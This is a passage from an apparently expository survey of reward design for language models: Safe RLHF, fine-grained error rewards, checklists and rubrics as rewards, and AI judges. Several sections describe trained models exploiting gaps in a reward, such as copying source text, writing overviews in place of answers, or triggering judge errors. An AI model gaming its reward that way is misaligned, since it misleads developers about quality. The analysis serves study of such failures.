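The limit applies to the average cost, so it doesn't rule out every harmful response. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of d = 0 even though one response is clearly harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit.

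Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent on a set of mostly provocative test prompts. Human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful than the original.

To test whether the separate questions mattered, the team had annotators relabel the first round's responses with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed with each other 61.7 per cent of the time on overall preference, compared with 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety. When researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90 per cent of the separate ones but fewer than 80 per cent of the overall ones. Helpfulness and safety conflicted in many of these prompts, so each annotator answering the overall question had to decide how to weigh them. Separate questions would probably help less in a dataset like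 MultiPref, where the criteria rarely conflict.

A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful but gained much less in harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison with a larger dataset, which people and AI models labeled together. The table shows how often the trained model beat the same model before training.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, one preference | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, one preference | Harmlessness, separate labels |
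|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in all six comparisons, though in one by only 0.4 points. But both studies used ordinary reinforcement learning to train on the single preferences and Safe RLHF to train on the separate ones, so some of the improvement may come from Safe RLHF's constraint.

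### Errors marked passage by passage

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators where each error was as well as what kind it was. A small language model answered factual questions using passages supplied with them. Annotators marked any text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked incorrect or unverifiable facts, and noted missing information. The team trained a reward model for each type of error and combined them as

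reward = Σ_k w_k Σ_j R_k(x, y, j)

where R_k(x, y, j) is the score on criterion k for the jth piece of the response. For relevance the pieces are phrases, for facts they are sentences, and for completeness there is one piece, the whole answer. The relevance and fact models give each piece +1 if they find no error and −1 if they find one. The language model receives each score at the end of the piece that earned it. (A further penalty, common in this kind of training, keeps the model close to its starting point.)

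The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the model adds a sentence that is true but consists of two irrelevant phrases. Leaving completeness aside, the sentence earns 0.5 for being true and loses 0.6 for being irrelevant, so adding it lowers the reward by 0.1. If the weight on relevance falls to 0.2, adding the same sentence raises the reward by 0.1. Consistent with this, lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 in training made answers 46 per cent longer on average. According to the reward models, the share of phrases without a relevance error fell from 64 to 43 per cent, while the share of sentences without a factual error rose from 76 to 86 per cent.

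Wu and colleagues also had the same group of workers compare pairs of answers overall and trained a second language model on those preferences. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question. The reward model trained on overall preferences predicted 57.2 per cent of human choices, while the completeness model predicted 70.9 per cent of comparisons on its own criterion.

People then compared the two language models' answers to 200 questions. The model trained on separate errors gave the more complete answer in 19.5 per cent of cases and the less complete one in 9.5 per cent, with ties in the rest. It also made fewer factual errors. On overall quality it won 30.5 per cent and lost 24.5 per cent, or 61 wins to 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, the model trained on overall preferences had no advantage even on overall quality, which it was trained to improve.

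### How close these studies come to a matched test

Of these three studies, Wu and colleagues' comes closest to directly testing human criterion judgments against human verdicts. The same workers judged answers to the same questions in both ways, the team trained a language model on each kind of judgment, and people compared the models' answers. But the model trained on separate errors also received a reward for each piece of an answer, while the other received one reward at the end.

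Another of the team's experiments shows that this difference matters. The team trained a model to be less toxic, using one criterion and one automatic scorer. A reward for the whole text lowered the toxicity score to 0.130, and a reward after every sentence lowered it to 0.081. Locating the problem helped even with only one criterion, so it may also explain much of the advantage in the question-answering experiment.

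None of the three studies changes only the labels. In a clean test, one group of annotators would give only overall verdicts, and another would judge the same pairs criterion by criterion. Researchers would then train one reward model on the verdicts and one on each criterion, give every reward at the end of the response, and combine the criterion rewards with fixed weights. Finally, people who had no part in the labeling would compare the two resulting language models.

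### Checklists and rubrics as rewards

In more recent work, AI models often do the annotators' job. One model writes criteria for each prompt, and a judge model checks each response against them. A request for a translation and a request for medical advice can then have different criteria instead of sharing the same short list.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made checklists for 130,000 real user requests. To write each checklist, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large language model, looked at several responses of varying quality, listed the ways a response could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The same model then scored pairs of new responses on every item. Where a short program could check an item, such as whether a text contains three commas, the team averaged the program's result with the model's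 score. They labeled the response with the higher weighted average as preferred and trained a smaller model on the pairs through direct preference optimization.

The team repeated the training with preferences from two existing reward models. Skywork gives one overall score, while ArmoRM combines scores on a fixed set of criteria. In another version, the 72B model gave each response a single score without a checklist.

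| Source of the preferences | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B model, single score | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B model, checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only source that never lowered a score. It did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether a response meets specific requirements. Skywork did better on the last two, where an AI judge compares whole responses, and had a large lead on AlpacaEval. As Bansal and colleagues found with ratings and comparisons, models tend to do best when the test resembles the training labels.

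The last two rows of the table are the fairest test of the checklist itself, since the same model made the judgments in both. The checklist scored higher on all five benchmarks. The programs account for only part of this advantage, because the FollowBench score was still 73.8 without them.

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested their checklist scores on RewardBench, where both reward models were more accurate than the checklist in most categories. On safety, for example, ArmoRM scored 90.5 and the checklist 71.4. So a reward model that is better at picking the preferred response can be worse for training a language model. The HelpSteer2 comparison should therefore be read with caution, because it judged ratings and preferences mainly by their RewardBench scores.

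Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for questions in medicine and science. Their basic formula is

r = Σ_j w_j c_j / Σ_j w_j

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. An AI model wrote each rubric from a reference answer and marked every item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These categories have weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

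One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven items with a total weight of 5.3. A response that does the arithmetic correctly and then recommends all 780 units, with no warning, would fail the items on safe dosing, partial correction and overcorrection. It would still meet the other four and earn 2.7 out of 5.3, or 51 per cent of the reward. Training compares responses to the same prompt, and this one would score below a safe answer but above a cautious answer that skipped the calculation and the patient's details.

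The baseline here was a single score from 1 to 10 by the same AI judge. The comparison did not include a reward model trained on preferences. The table gives results on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that uses rubrics written by physicians.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Single score | 23.9% |
| Single score, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
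| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric, and giving it both worked best. The test is somewhat biased toward rubrics because it also scores responses against one. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with no rubric, the advantage over a single score was smaller, a relative gain of up to 7 per cent.

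For the rubric versions in this table, the judge reads the rubric and gives the whole response one score instead of using the formula. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall than adding up the items, though it is harder to inspect. The strongest version of their method therefore ends in something like an overall verdict.

The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes two later projects. One combined rubric rewards for open-ended questions with automatic answer checking for questions that have a definite answer, and the combination worked better than either method alone. The other used rubrics in mathematics to penalize false reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

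### What a model does with a quality nobody listed

A quality missing from the list has a weight of zero, so training will push the model to sacrifice it for any gain on the listed criteria.

Wu and colleagues showed this by removing one reward model at a time. Without the relevance model, answers became 76 per cent longer because the language model copied large parts of the source passages. The share of phrases without a relevance error fell from 52 to 25 per cent, while the completeness score nearly tripled. Without the fact model, answers were shorter and more relevant, but the share of sentences without a factual error fell from 83 to 64 per cent. A developer who looked only at the other two scores would have seen relevance improve and might have missed the false statements.

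Viswanathan and colleagues found in early experiments that their model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, presumably because an overview can touch on every checklist item. They then added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. Under this requirement, the response must directly address the request without off-topic material and suit the context in tone.

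An annotator giving an overall verdict can mark down an answer for a fault that nobody anticipated. But annotators who give only verdicts overlook some faults, particularly factual errors. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on overall preferences made more relevance errors than it had before training, even though the annotators had been told to consider every error they could find.

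### Poor rubrics

A rubric can also list the wrong things. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,147 pairs of responses that are easy to misjudge, for example because the worse one is much longer or more polished. Experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no items for each prompt without seeing the responses.

In a small study, two people judged 100 of the pairs using either the experts' rubrics or ones written by Gemini, Google's AI model. They chose the better response 92 per cent of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61 per cent with Gemini's. When Gemini was the judge, it scored 83 per cent with the experts' rubrics and 54 per cent with its own. The gap is too large to be chance, but nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so it isn't clear whether the generated rubrics misled people or failed to help. The pairs are also harder than typical ones.

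In one prompt, the user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the response to point this out and ask for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favors a response that assumes 3 per cent over one that asks. The generated rubrics did worst on safety prompts. AI judges using them picked the better response only 25 to 39 per cent of the time, because the rubrics often rewarded doing what the user asked when the right response was to refuse. With the experts' rubrics, the judges were right around 90 per cent of the time or more on these prompts.

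Generating more rubrics for the same prompt barely helped. Across five methods, between 54 and 76 per cent of the generated items matched nothing in the experts' rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these items hallucinated, which is too harsh, since an item can be sensible without being on the experts' list. But the methods also missed about half or more of the experts' items, and training can exploit such omissions.

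These results seem to conflict with those of Gunjal and colleagues, whose AI-written rubrics trained a model as well as human-written ones did. The most likely explanation is that their rubric writer had a good reference answer to work from. Without one, the HealthBench score dropped by about four points. An AI model may be able to turn a good answer into criteria but unable to work out from the prompt alone what a good answer needs. RubricBench also differs in measuring only how well judges choose between two responses, on pairs picked to be misleading, and no one trained a model on its rubrics.

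### Mistakes by the judge

Even a good rubric is useful only if the judge applies it accurately. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 AI models on 2,458 single rubric items that people had already checked. The highest model scores were 94.7 per cent on research reports and 89.4 per cent on coding sessions, with met and unmet items weighted equally. Individual people scored about the same, at 94.5 and 90.5 per cent.

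A judge can agree with a person about ordinary outputs and still be a risky source of rewards. In one case, a hidden instruction told an assistant to protect secrets and never mention the instruction. The assistant refused to reveal a password but cited the hidden instruction as its reason. The judge marked the instruction as kept secret because the assistant had refused to reveal the password. If a judge repeatedly makes a mistake like this, training will reward the responses that trigger it, and they will become more common.

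Adding more judges may not fix this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several AI judges with human labels on graded criteria from existing datasets. The judges agreed with each other more than with people on all seven sets of criteria. On ratings from HelpSteer2, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people, where 1 is perfect. Some of this gap may come from rating conventions that the judges were never given. Even so, a second AI judge could approve the same flawed responses as the first, both during training and when the developer tests the finished model.

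### Better lists, penalties and an overall score

Developers can improve a rubric by basing it on real responses. Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists written from the prompt alone with checklists that also drew on several responses of varying quality. Using the responses raised the FollowBench score from 72.8 to 75.3 but made no difference on InFoBench. Longer rubrics may also help. When Gunjal and colleagues kept only the essential items, the HealthBench score fell from 37.2 to 34.9 per cent.

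There is less evidence for penalties. Removing the pitfall items did not change the HealthBench score, which stayed at 37.2 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that an AI model can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make. If so, penalties might work better when people write them after reading the trained model's responses, much as annotators tried to make Sparrow break each rule.

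The remaining option is to include an overall judgment alongside the criteria. Sparrow did this with human preferences, and the extra requirement in Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists does it in a limited way. An overall score can penalize a response that meets every criterion but is still bad. But it also brings back the unstated trade-offs that separate criteria were supposed to remove, especially if an AI judge gives the score.

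A developer could instead keep human verdicts out of the reward and use them as a check. People would compare responses from successive versions of the model without seeing the rubric. If the rubric score keeps rising while people stop preferring the newer version, the model is probably exploiting a gap in the rubric or an error by the judge.
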